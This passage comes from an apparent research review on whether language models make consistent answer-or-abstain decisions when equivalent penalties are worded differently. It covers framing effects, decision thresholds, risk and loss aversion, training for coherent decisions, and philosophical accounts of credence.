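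In that condition, a right answer earned nothing, a wrong one lost 1 point, and refusing earned nothing. The threshold is (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, so answering could never do better than refusing, however sure the model was. But on graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time, depending on the model. An unstable credence can't explain this, because refusing is the better choice at every credence below 1.

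Wu and colleagues then removed the science question and offered only a gamble with four choices, such as four boxes, and the same payoffs. Across 100 paraphrases of this prompt, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could identify a gamble with nothing to win, but mostly failed to apply this ability when the gamble came with a science question.

The researchers suggest that the models had each skill the task requires but had trouble combining them. Alternatively, the models may have valued answering in itself, whatever points the prompt awarded. A model that valued giving an answer at 0.2 points would answer whenever it was more than 80% sure, since the expected loss would then be less than 0.2. An empty box would not have this added value. This explanation would also require considerable overconfidence, because GPT-4o's scores imply that it got only about half of these questions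 right.

Splitting the task into separate prompts gives some support to the researchers' explanation. In one prompt the model answered the question, in another it rated its confidence in the answer, and in a third it used both to decide whether to submit. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the separate prompts raised six models' average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely changed the average, which was −3.43. Refusing every question would have scored 0, so even with separate prompts the models were still answering too often.

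With separate prompts, the models were also much more likely to write out an expected-value calculation. In an example from Wu and colleagues without such a calculation, a model was 95% confident in its answer but declined because a loss of 8 points seemed too large compared with a gain of 1. The expected payoff of answering was 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points, so it should have answered. The model had its confidence estimate and the payoffs but didn't weigh the penalty by its probability.

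Separate prompts also helped two early reasoning models. With the same payoffs, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. The ability to reason before answering was therefore not enough to make these models weigh the payoffs properly.

### Gain and loss wordings of a stated chance

In their study of advice, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the probability, stated as a chance of success in the gain wording and as a chance of not succeeding in the loss wording. The models didn't need to estimate the odds, so a change in their advice can't come simply from different estimates.

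The study covered 240 decisions at four levels of probability. Across seven models, the recommendation changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.41% of 6,644 matched groups, and 98.1% of these changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". The share of groups that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

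The models also rated the proposed action as riskier under the loss wording, by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. The wording might have changed how the models assessed the situation before they chose, even though the prompt stated the chance of success. But the models had to give their recommendation before the risk rating, so a model could also have chosen a rating to match the advice it had just given.

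Because these prompts stated no payoffs, they implied no threshold, so a change in advice isn't necessarily an error. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may sound more worried about failing than someone who mentions the chance of success, and a human adviser could reasonably respond with more caution.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a fix on three models and 32 of the decisions. They rewrote each prompt in one standard form that gives the chance of a good outcome and then the chance of no good outcome. Changes fell from 34.20% to 6.68%, close to the 7.12% disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt.

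Rewriting the prompts is a practical fix, but it reveals little about the models. According to the paper, the gain and loss versions become the same sentence, so the rewritten prompts no longer differ in how they describe the chance. Any remaining changes in the models' decisions should then be about as common as those between repeats of the same prompt.

Another of their interventions is more informative about the models because it kept the gain or loss wording. It added an instruction to identify both probabilities and base the advice on them, however the prompt phrased the outcome. Changes fell only to 22.83%, about two thirds of their previous rate. One reason may be that the required format began with the recommendation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand couldn't write down the two probabilities before giving its advice.

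### How much depends on the scenario

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used choices closer to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Its four scenarios put at risk 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment and 600 hectares of forest. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the gamble kept either everything or nothing. The chance of keeping everything was 1 in 3 in two scenarios and between 10% and 50% in the others. The researchers described each scenario in two ways, by what would be kept and by what would be lost.

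All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording than under the gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose it 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording. The models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which this kind of difference in wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

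The size of these gaps also reflects the design. When the chance is 1 in 3, both options keep 200 units on average, so an agent that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. This is like a quiz question where the model's credence equals the threshold. A slight preference for one phrase could decide almost every choice. The same preference would change far fewer decisions in an ordinary set of questions, where most credences are some distance from the threshold.

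The gaps also depended on the exact sentences. When the researchers paraphrased the scenarios while keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the gap for a single model varied by 7 to 50 points. In another part of the study, the models could read up to four short notes about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the notes gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a model had become less sensitive to the wording.

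Changing the scenario reversed the effect of the loss wording on Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a scenario taken from the classic research, the loss wording raised the probability Jev assigned to choosing the risky option by 34.31 percentage points on average. In an edited scenario with the same structure, it lowered that probability by 10.67 points.

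Jev's choices hardly changed in either scenario. In the classic scenario, it chose the safe option in every response under the gain wording and in 97% of responses under the loss wording. In the edited scenario, it always chose the safe option. But the confidence it returned for the classic scenario fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%, meaning the probability of the safe option fell from about 95% to around 60%. This shift left the model much closer to changing its choice, but a count of decision flips would have missed most of it.

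The reversal is evidence against a general attitude to losses, at least in Jev. If descriptions of losses simply made Jev more willing to gamble, the risky option should have gained probability in both scenarios. Something specific to each scenario must also matter. The classic problem appears in many books and papers, so a model may partly reproduce the answers people usually give to it. Imperatrice and colleagues did not test this explanation for the framing task, but they warn more generally against judging a model only by familiar problems.

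### Can risk aversion explain the differences?

As with the bets and costs in the previous section, risk aversion could lead an agent whose credence stays the same to apply different thresholds to equivalent wordings. To see how large this effect could be, suppose the agent has 10 points and values any total at its square root. Gaining a point then adds less value than losing one takes away.

Under the points wording, a right answer brings the total to 11, a wrong one to 7, and abstaining leaves it at 10. The agent should answer when its credence is above

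(√10 − √7) / (√11 − √7) = 0.517 / 0.671 ≈ 0.77

Under partial credit, the totals are 11, 10 and 10.75, and the threshold is

(√10.75 − √10) / (√11 − √10) = 0.116 / 0.154 ≈ 0.75

Ordinary risk aversion over small stakes moves the threshold very little. If the agent's credences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than 2 questions in 100 would fall between the two thresholds, far too few to explain why OLMo 3 changed at least half of its decisions between the points-only prompt and the percentage-only prompt.

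The threshold under the points wording depends on the agent's starting balance. With 3 points, a wrong answer would leave the agent with nothing, and the threshold would rise to 0.87. With 100 points, it would be 0.75. The effect is therefore small unless the possible loss is a large share of what the agent already has. Prompts rarely mention a balance, so this calculation doesn't determine what a model should do.

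Risk aversion of this kind can't explain the gain and loss results. Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die lead to the same final outcome, so an agent that cares only about final outcomes should make the same choice under both descriptions, however much it dislikes risk.

Loss aversion is different, because it depends on what the agent counts as a loss. Suppose an agent measures losses from zero and treats each one as twice as bad as its stated value. A deduction of 3 points then counts as 6, and the threshold under the points wording rises to 6/(1 + 6), or about 0.86. Under partial credit, a wrong answer scores zero, which the agent doesn't count as a loss, so the threshold stays at 0.75.

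According to prospect theory, an account of human choice that Chandramouli and Gernand summarize, people also tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. To represent this, suppose instead that the agent weighs each gain or loss by the square root of its size, again measured from zero. A loss of 3 then feels only about 1.7 times as bad as a loss of 1. The table compares the thresholds under these assumptions.

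| Wording | Neutral towards risk | Square root of the total, from a balance of 10 | Losses count double | Square root of each gain and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points: +1, −3, 0 for abstaining | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Rescaled points: +0.25, −0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit: 1, 0, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Costs: 3 for a wrong answer, 1 for withholding a right one | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

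The last two columns show that an agent with a fixed credence could make quite different decisions under equivalent wordings if it measured gains and losses from the zero in the prompt. Doubling losses would lead to more abstention under points than under partial credit, while taking square roots would lead to less.

The evidence for loss aversion in language models is mixed. Loss aversion would fit the higher thresholds that weaker models often had for bets in Smolin and Wilder's study. If a model counts the possible loss double, its threshold for a 4-to-1 bet rises from 0.20 to 0.33, while its threshold under the matching cost wording stays at 0.20. But Moon's small models did the opposite of what loss aversion predicts, abstaining more under partial credit than under points when both prompts used the phrase "I don't know". Loss aversion also doesn't fit GPT-5 mini, which answered just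 as often when Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling the model that its answer has an 80% chance of being right and adding 3 points to every payoff, so that a right answer earns 4, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 3. An agent that maximizes expected points should answer under both the original and the new payoffs, because its threshold stays at 75%. An agent that counts losses double should abstain under the original payoffs and answer under the new ones. An agent that values each gain or loss by the square root of its size should answer under the original payoffs and abstain under the new ones, because its threshold rises from 63% to 87%.

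## Can training or prompting make decisions agree across wordings?

Training and prompting can both help, but the gains shrink under wordings unlike those in training. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six small models on eight descriptions of the same penalties. When the models had to reply at once, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. After training, the best models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions under familiar wordings. Moon trained a model on a single wording, and the model went back to answering almost every question when the prompt also asked for a short reply.

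Rewriting every prompt in one standard form, the simpler remedy described in the previous section, works only if someone knows the wording needs converting and converts it correctly. The training is meant to produce a model that does the conversion itself.

### Eight descriptions of one decision

The researchers took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, 200 in total. A case might describe a student's record, a loan application or the temperature and speed of a machine. The model estimates how likely an event is, such as the student dropping out, and decides whether to act on that possibility.

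The researchers set the ratio of the false-positive cost (acting when the event doesn't happen) to the false-negative cost at 10:1, 10:2, 1:1, 2:10 or 1:10. The thresholds for acting are therefore about 0.91, 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.09. No prompt states the threshold, so the model has to derive it from the payoffs.

The table gives the eight wordings for the ratio 2:10, with a threshold of 1/6.

| Kind of wording | Name | What the prompt offers |
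|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600 |
| Protection | Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for cover against a loss of 600 |
| Bet or trade | Betting | Stake 100 to win 500 if the event happens |
| Bet or trade | Trading | Buy a contract for 100 that makes a profit of 500 if the event happens |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Contingency | Take a flat fee of 100, or be paid 600 only if the event happens |
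| Sure or uncertain payment | Holdout | Sell an asset for 100 today, or wait for 600 that comes only if the event happens |
| Ratio | Loss ratio | Failing to act when the event happens is 5 times as costly as acting when it doesn't |
| Ratio | Utility ratio | Acting correctly earns 5 times as much as holding back correctly |

Suppose the model assigns a 30% chance to the student dropping out. Under the intervention wording, stepping in has a certain loss of 100 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.30 × 600 = 180, so stepping in is better by 80. Under the betting wording, the bet has an expected value of 0.30 × 500 − 0.70 × 100 = 80 and declining is worth 0, so betting is also better by 80. If the model assigns a 10% chance instead, stepping in and betting are each worse by 40.

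The intervention wording could also lead a model to count the same loss twice, even if the model never misjudges a bet. The wording describes stepping in as averting a loss of 600, and then describes doing nothing as incurring a loss of 600. A model that counted the 600 both as a gain from stepping in and as a loss from doing nothing would have a threshold of 100/1,200, or 1/12. It would then step in at a credence of 12%, when it should hold back.

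Whether acting is the safe choice or the gamble also depends on the wording. Buying insurance replaces a possible loss with a certain cost, whereas betting risks money that the model could have kept. An agent that counts each loss double could therefore buy the insurance but decline the bet at the same credence. But if its credences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 2% of its decisions across the eight wordings and five cost ratios would differ from those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff.

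### A belief that moves, or an action that doesn't follow

The researchers first ask the model five times for the probability of the event, using a prompt that mentions no payoffs or actions, and average the replies. Then, in a new conversation, they give the model the same evidence with one of the eight wordings, and it states a probability again along with its decision.

Suppose the average was 0.30, and the model then receives the bet with a threshold of 1/6. If it states 0.10 and declines, the decision is consistent with that probability, which is below the threshold, but the stated probability has fallen by 0.20. If it still states 0.30 and declines, the decision is inconsistent with its stated probability, which is above the threshold.

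The study measures these two failures separately. The belief error is the average distance between the earlier probability and the one stated with the decision. The decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same reply. A model that states a badly distorted probability but acts on it correctly has no decision error.

The paper does not report how often decisions flip between wordings, but the decision error limits how often they could. If a model states the same probability under two wordings, its decisions can differ only when one of them contradicts that probability. At most 4% of decisions could therefore flip if the decision error is 2% under each wording, and at most half if it is 25%.

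### Separating a shift in belief from sampling noise

The models' replies vary from one run to the next, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7. Even a model with a steady belief would therefore seem to change its mind a little. The researchers estimate how large this apparent change would be and call it the noise floor:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

σ_C is the standard deviation of the probabilities that the model states with its decisions, and σ_A is the standard deviation of those it states without payoffs. The second variance is divided by 5 because the earlier belief is an average of five replies. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average distance if the distribution is normal. The researchers estimate both standard deviations by comparing repeated replies to the same prompts.

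Suppose both spreads are 0.10. The floor is 0.80 × √(0.010 + 0.002), or about 0.09. If the measured belief error is 0.20, the excess over the floor is √(0.20² − 0.09²), or about 0.18. The formula subtracts squares because independent sources of variation add as squares. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.20 directly would give 0.11 and understate the shift.

The result is approximate because the data don't fit a normal distribution well. In short replies, the models mostly used round probabilities, and about half of the repeated pairs were identical. The researchers describe the floor as a reference point and say that subtracting it can't recover the true shift.

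### Training a model on its own earlier belief

The training examples pair each decision prompt with a reply that contains the model's own average probability and the action that follows from it. If the model gave a student a 30% chance of dropping out, the target reply is 0.30 with "BET YES" under the betting wording and 0.30 with "INTERVENE" under the intervention wording. The training never uses the actual outcome, so the model learns to report 0.30 and act on it even if the student was almost certain to drop out. Its decisions can therefore become more consistent without its judgements becoming more accurate.

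Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, also use a model's own responses as training data. They train it to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question, which made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues. A model trained only to act the same way across different wordings of a penalty could do so by always abstaining. The training targets in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* rule this out because the correct action changes with the costs.

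The researchers trained each model in two styles, one that gives only a probability and a decision and one that reasons first. For each reasoning example, they took a piece of the model's own reasoning about the case, replaced its final probability with the average, and added a program-generated calculation based on the payoffs in the prompt.

The researchers tested whether the models had learned the rule or only the specific wordings by repeating the training eight times in each style, leaving out two wordings each time. In four of these runs, the two wordings were of the same kind, such as betting and trading, so the model had no practice with that kind. In the other four, they were of different kinds, so the model still trained on a wording similar to each one left out, such as trading when betting was left out. Five subjects, including wildfires and heart disease, never appeared in training.

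### What prompting and training achieved

The six models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the decision errors that the paper reports.

| Condition | Models | Decisions that contradict the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| No training, reply at once | All six | about 25% to 50% |
| No training, reason first | Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B | 5% to 8% |
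| No training, reason first, with or without worked examples | The other three | 15% to 50% |
| Trained to reply at once, unseen kind of wording | All six | 16% to 43% |
| Trained to reason first, familiar wordings | Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B | under 2% |

The three more capable models achieved much of the improvement without training when they were prompted to estimate the probability, work out the expected value of each option and choose the option with the higher value. Their error fell to between 5% and 8%.

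This wasn't enough for the other three, weaker models, which still erred in 15% to 50% of decisions even when the prompt also contained worked examples. The first example offers a choice between paying 50 for certain and losing 300 if an event with probability 0.20 happens. It shows that the expected losses are 50 and 60, so paying is better. The second compares a sure payment of 100 with an uncertain one worth 155 on average. The researchers describe the examples as neutral between the wordings, but the first has the same structure as the intervention and insurance prompts, and the second resembles the contingency prompt. Training the three models to reason cut their errors several-fold.

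Training the models to reply immediately lowered the decision error for every model on every group of test prompts. The improvement carried over almost completely to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error on new subjects was within 3 percentage points of the error on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower.

In every model trained to reply immediately, the error was higher on new wordings similar to those in training than on the training wordings themselves, and higher still on new kinds of wording. On these new kinds, the models were still inconsistent in 16% to 43% of decisions, although each did better than before training.

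Training models to reason didn't solve this problem. On a kind of wording not seen in training, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B made more errors after this training than the untrained models did when told to reason. The generated calculations may have taught them a fixed layout for each familiar wording, which they then applied where it didn't fit. The untrained models had not learned these layouts, so they would have had to work from the payoffs they were given.

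Beliefs followed the opposite pattern. Before training, mentioning payoffs moved the stated probability by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the noise when the models replied at once, and by 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned. Training to reply at once reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. Describing the payoffs in a wording not seen in training added at most 0.02, but asking about a kind of event not seen in training made the shift two to three times as large.

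Training to reason helped less with beliefs. It reduced how much beliefs shifted across wordings in four of the models, but prompting Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B to reason kept their beliefs about as steady.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

A model that has learned to decide under any wording might also decide when the prompt doesn't give enough information. The researchers therefore replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model had to say which cost was missing, if any, and decide only when the prompt gave both.

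The untrained models that replied at once identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always replying that nothing was missing. After training to reply at once, Gemma E2B was right 85% of the time and the others at least 93%.

But models that learned from this training to check for missing costs misapplied the payoffs in 12% to 27% of the cases that gave both costs. The researchers got better results by splitting the task between two trained models. The first checked whether both costs were present and, if they were, passed the case to the second, which was trained only to calculate and decide. For five of the six models tested, this arrangement gave the highest overall accuracy, between 88% and 99%. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that models chose better when separate prompts handled the answer, the confidence and the decision.

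### A model trained on one wording

Moon trained the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions. When a training example included a scoring rule, it was the partial-credit rule from *Nature*, with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The target for these examples was the answer if the adjusted self-rating was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon had used the same kind of self-rating to estimate how often models should abstain. Examples with no rule, or with an instruction never to abstain, always had an answer as the target.

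Moon then tested the model with prompts that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives the share of questions it answered, averaged over three training runs.

| Prompt | Threshold | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-credit rule, threshold used in training | 0.5 | 21% | 31% |
| Partial-credit rule, new threshold | 0.75 | 38% | 1% |
| The same, with "Keep your reply to a few words" | 0.75 | 97% | 94% |
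| The same, with the "I abstain" line | 0.75 | 3% | 6% |
| Percentage and partial credit, paraphrased | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |
| Percentage alone | 0.75 | 93% | 37% |
| Points: lose 1 for a mistake | 0.5 | 40% | 36% |
| Points: lose 3 | 0.75 | 42% | 36% |
| Points: lose 4 | 0.8 | 46% | 39% |

Training reduced the share of questions answered under the original rule to 1% at a threshold of 0.75. A request for a few words raised it to between 93% and 94%, depending on the run. The untrained model had reacted to this request in much the same way.

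The model's behavior on the points prompts changed little. The trained model answered 32% to 42% of questions across the three runs, and it answered no fewer when a mistake lost 4 points than when it lost 1. Based on the adjusted ratings behind the training targets, it should have answered about 36% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 10% at 0.75. Its rate was therefore close to right when a mistake lost 1 point, but only because it answered about as often regardless of the penalty.

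Training made the model's answer rates more similar across some wordings. The gap between the two paraphrases shrank by more than half, but at least 28% of the model's decisions must have differed between them in every training run.

The model also failed to learn a consistent rule for the wording it was trained on. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although a lower threshold should never lead to fewer answers. One possible reason is that training included only two thresholds, and at 0.9 the target was to abstain on 96.7% of questions. Moon therefore trained another version at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This version answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

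Yet this version was just as sensitive to wording. With the request for a few words, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Under the points prompts, it answered 39%, 40% and 43% as the loss rose from 1 to 3 to 4. Training on more thresholds had taught it to adjust to the number in a familiar sentence, but not to an equivalent penalty worded differently. The exact figures are less certain because this version had a single training run and 50% more examples, but the effect of the request for a few words is far too large for that to matter.

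### What could explain the contrast

The two studies trained their models differently in several ways, and they also tested them differently.

| | *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings in training | Six of eight, in each run | One |
| Thresholds | Five, from 0.09 to 0.91 | Two, or four in the later version |
| What the model learns to write | A probability and a decision, sometimes with a calculation | An answer or "I don't know" |
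| What it decides | Whether to act on a claim in the prompt | Whether to give its own answer |
| Unseen prompts | New descriptions of the payoffs | New descriptions, and added requests about the reply |

Training on several wordings of the penalty may help, because a model trained on only one can learn to react to that sentence instead of to the meaning the wordings share. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found evidence of this in a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained models to move with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4. As training went on, success under the new instructions fell to nearly zero. But when the researchers gave the new instructions and still accepted the old words as answers, the models did almost as well as on the original puzzle, so they could still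 solve it but were ignoring the changed instruction. When each training example used random words for the four directions, the models became much better at following new instructions.

Writing out a probability could matter too, because a model that has just written "0.30" can compare that number with the payoffs. Moon's model had to go straight from the question to an answer or "I don't know". A written calculation may help further. In nearly every comparison among models trained on several wordings, those that learned to reason made fewer decision errors than those that replied immediately. Lin and colleagues also found that worked reasoning helped models with harder puzzles, while varied prompts helped them with new instructions.

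Part of the contrast may come from the tests. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* kept the required form of the reply the same under all eight wordings. The researchers never added a sentence like "Keep your reply to a few words", so their models might also be vulnerable to one. The size of the improvement can't be compared directly because their decision error compares an action with a stated probability, and Moon's model didn't state one.

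No experiment isolates any of these differences. One could train four versions of OLMo 3 on Moon's questions, using either one wording or six and asking for a reply with or without a probability. If the number of wordings is what matters, both versions trained on six wordings should respond to the points prompts. If writing a probability is enough, the version trained on one wording with a probability should also respond to them.

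Such an experiment would need to count flips on individual questions, because training on varied wordings can improve average performance without making decisions agree. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared several ways of training four models on paraphrased instructions for ordinary language tasks. Mixing paraphrases into the training raised average performance but didn't reliably reduce the variation on individual examples. For 57% of the trainable weights, at least two phrasings of an instruction called for opposite changes, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of the total. In models where all the weights could change, methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Moon and the researchers who used eight wordings both kept the original weights fixed and trained small additional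 sets of weights, so it is unclear whether these methods would help in their setups.

A developer who only needs consistent decisions can also apply the threshold outside the model. The developer asks the model how confident it is, using a prompt that doesn't mention a penalty, and a program compares that confidence with the threshold, so the wording of the penalty can't affect the decision.

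## Does a failure show that the model has no stable credence?

A failure alone doesn't show this. Once repeated runs have ruled out chance, the prediction that a model will decide alike under two equivalent wordings depends on four assumptions:

1. The model has a credence in its answer, and this credence is the same under both wordings.
2. The credence guides the choice to answer or abstain.
3. The wordings imply the same threshold given what the model values, and the model works out that threshold from each of them.
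4. The model applies the threshold correctly.

If all four assumptions are true, the decisions match, so a mismatch means that at least one is false, but it doesn't show which. To blame an unstable credence, we need separate reasons to think that the model understood the rule and applied it. For many models, we have reasons to think that it failed to do one or the other. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often answered science questions even when a right answer earned nothing, which made refusing the better choice at every credence.

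The strength of a flip as evidence against a stable credence depends on how often a model with a stable credence would flip anyway. Suppose such a model is bad at working out thresholds and flips 40% of its decisions, while a model with no credence flips 50%. A flip is then only 1.25 times as likely without a credence, which is very weak evidence. If the stable model would flip only 2% of its decisions, a flip is 25 times as likely without a credence. A flip is therefore stronger evidence when the model handles payoffs well than when it is a small model that can barely compare two stated percentages. Collecting more flips doesn't solve the problem of weak evidence, because one misreading of the rule could cause them all.

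### Three explanations and five questions

Which decisions flip between wordings can be more informative than how many flip. Suppose a researcher measures a model's credence on five questions with a prompt that mentions no penalty, then asks each question twice, once with the penalty worded as points and once as a bet, both with a threshold of 0.75. The table shows the model's decisions under the points wording and two possible sets of decisions under the bet wording.

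| Credence | Points | Bet: nested result | Bet: crossing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | answers | answers | answers |
| 0.85 | answers | declines | declines |
| 0.70 | declines | declines | answers |
| 0.60 | declines | declines | declines |
| 0.40 | declines | declines | declines |

In the nested result, every question the model answers under the bet is one it also answers under points. A shifted threshold explains this without requiring any change in the model's credences. The model makes exactly these decisions if it requires a credence of 0.80 under points and 0.90 under the bet.

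A shifted threshold can't explain the crossing result. At any threshold low enough for the model to answer the question with a credence of 0.70, it would also answer the one at 0.85, which it declined. Unless the choice was noisy, either a credence changed or the choice depended on something besides credence and the threshold.

| Explanation | Questions answered under the two wordings | Probability stated under each wording |
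|---|---|---|
| One credence, but the threshold shifts | Nested | The same |
| The credence changes with the wording | Nested if every credence moves the same way, otherwise possibly crossing | Different, and in line with each decision |
| No credence guides the choice | Crossing, or nested according to some other property of the questions | Unrelated to the decisions |

A nested result doesn't prove that the credence was steady. If the bet lowered all five credences by 0.15, they would be 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.25, and a model with a fixed threshold of 0.75 would answer only the first question. A higher threshold with unchanged credences could produce the same decisions. To tell whether the credences or the threshold changed, the researcher has to measure the credences under the bet as well.

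Repeated runs put an upper limit on how much of a crossing result noise can explain. Suppose the bet only raises the threshold for answering. Then for any question, the chance of answering under points, a, is at least as high as the chance under the bet, b. The chance that the model answers under the bet but declines under points, which is the unexpected direction, is b(1 − a), and this can't be more than a(1 − a). Two runs of the points wording differ with probability 2a(1 − a). Over all the questions, flips in the unexpected direction should therefore number at most half the flips between repeats. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 12 decisions flipped between repeats, so noise could explain about 6 flips in the unexpected direction. There were 20 in each direction, which is too many for a raised threshold with that much noise.

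But a wording might also make the model's choices depend less sharply on its credence. On the log-odds scale used earlier, a model with a threshold of 0.75 and a slope of 5 answers 96% of questions at a credence of 0.85 and 3% at 0.60. With a slope of 1, it answers 65% and 33%. If two wordings produced these two slopes, some answers would become abstentions and some abstentions would become answers, even though the model's credences and threshold stayed the same.

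### Published evidence on nesting

The studies of equivalent penalties described so far report abstention rates or fitted curves, but not which questions a model answered under both wordings. The nearest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' test of gain and loss wordings. The two most common changes in the models' advice, both towards caution under the loss wording, made up about 92% of all changes. A shifted threshold would produce this one-sided pattern, but the prompts stated no payoffs and the figure combines seven models.

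Moon checked for nesting within a single wording by looking for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which would not happen if its credences were fixed. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the small models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the rate ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% between versions.

Even violations on 40% of questions might not require unstable credences. When Moon drew five replies to the same prompt from the released OLMo 3 at a temperature of 1, the decisions disagreed on 55% of questions. If those five decisions had been randomly assigned to five thresholds, 80% to 90% of the disagreements would have looked like violations, or 44% to 50% of all questions. The main experiment used a temperature of 0, so it didn't have this kind of randomness, but a different percentage in the prompt might change a close decision just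 as easily.

Other results suggest that something like a credence does guide the choice. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the small models answered only 7% to 9% of questions, and the threshold had almost no effect on their choices. Yet 81% to 84% of those answers were right, compared with 47% when the models had to answer everything. Moon found no clear improvement from selecting the same number of questions by the model's own rating of its answers. The choice to answer evidently depended on something that tracked how likely the model was to be right, even though the stated penalty had little effect.

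Smolin and Wilder's test of a second hidden number gives indirect evidence for nesting. Adding that number barely improved predictions. It should have helped more if changes in wording had often reordered the cases, so that a model preferred to screen one patient but to bet on another. The evidence is weaker for the less capable models, whose decisions were harder to predict.

### Does having a credence require consistent bets?

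Whether a mismatch rules out a stable credence also depends on how credence is defined. Bruno de Finetti's *Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources* (1937) defines a person's probability for an event as the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who considers 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the Suez Canal opened in 1869 has a credence of 0.8. If the price they consider fair depends on how the seller describes the ticket, they have no single credence under this definition.

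De Finetti also showed that a trader can exploit inconsistent prices. A person who pays 80 cents for the ticket under one description and sells it for 70 cents under another has lost 10 cents, whatever the date is. Abstaining is less risky, because a model that declines a bet doesn't take the other side of it. At a credence of 0.8, a model that answers when the penalty is stated in points but declines the matching bet misses an expected gain of 0.2 points, but nobody can use this mismatch alone to guarantee that the model loses.

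The British philosopher Frank Ramsey also measured belief by betting, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), but he named several ways the measurement can go wrong. An extra sum of money may be worth less to someone who already has a lot, a person may be unusually eager or reluctant to bet, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion. The first two would shift the threshold and the third would shift the credence, so Ramsey anticipated two of the three explanations above.

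Economists often derive credences from choices in a more general way. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains that the statistician Leonard Savage's approach treats an agent as having credences if its preferences satisfy certain rules. Savage represented an act by its outcome in each possible state of the world. Answering under the points wording and accepting the matching bet are therefore the same act, since both gain 1 point if the answer is right and lose 3 if it is wrong. A model that does one but not the other lacks the consistent preferences the theory needs to assign it a credence.

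Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, reject definitions of this kind. They imagine a Zen monk who believes some things more strongly than others but has no preferences. He has no reason to accept or decline any bet, yet he still has credences. On their view, bets can be evidence of a credence, but a credence does not consist of bets.

A language model may resemble the monk. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a researcher can offer a model a bet but can't pay it, and that it isn't clear the model would care about money if it had any. The paper therefore proposes looking for beliefs inside the model, in the form of an internal state that marks a statement as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to work out what to write.

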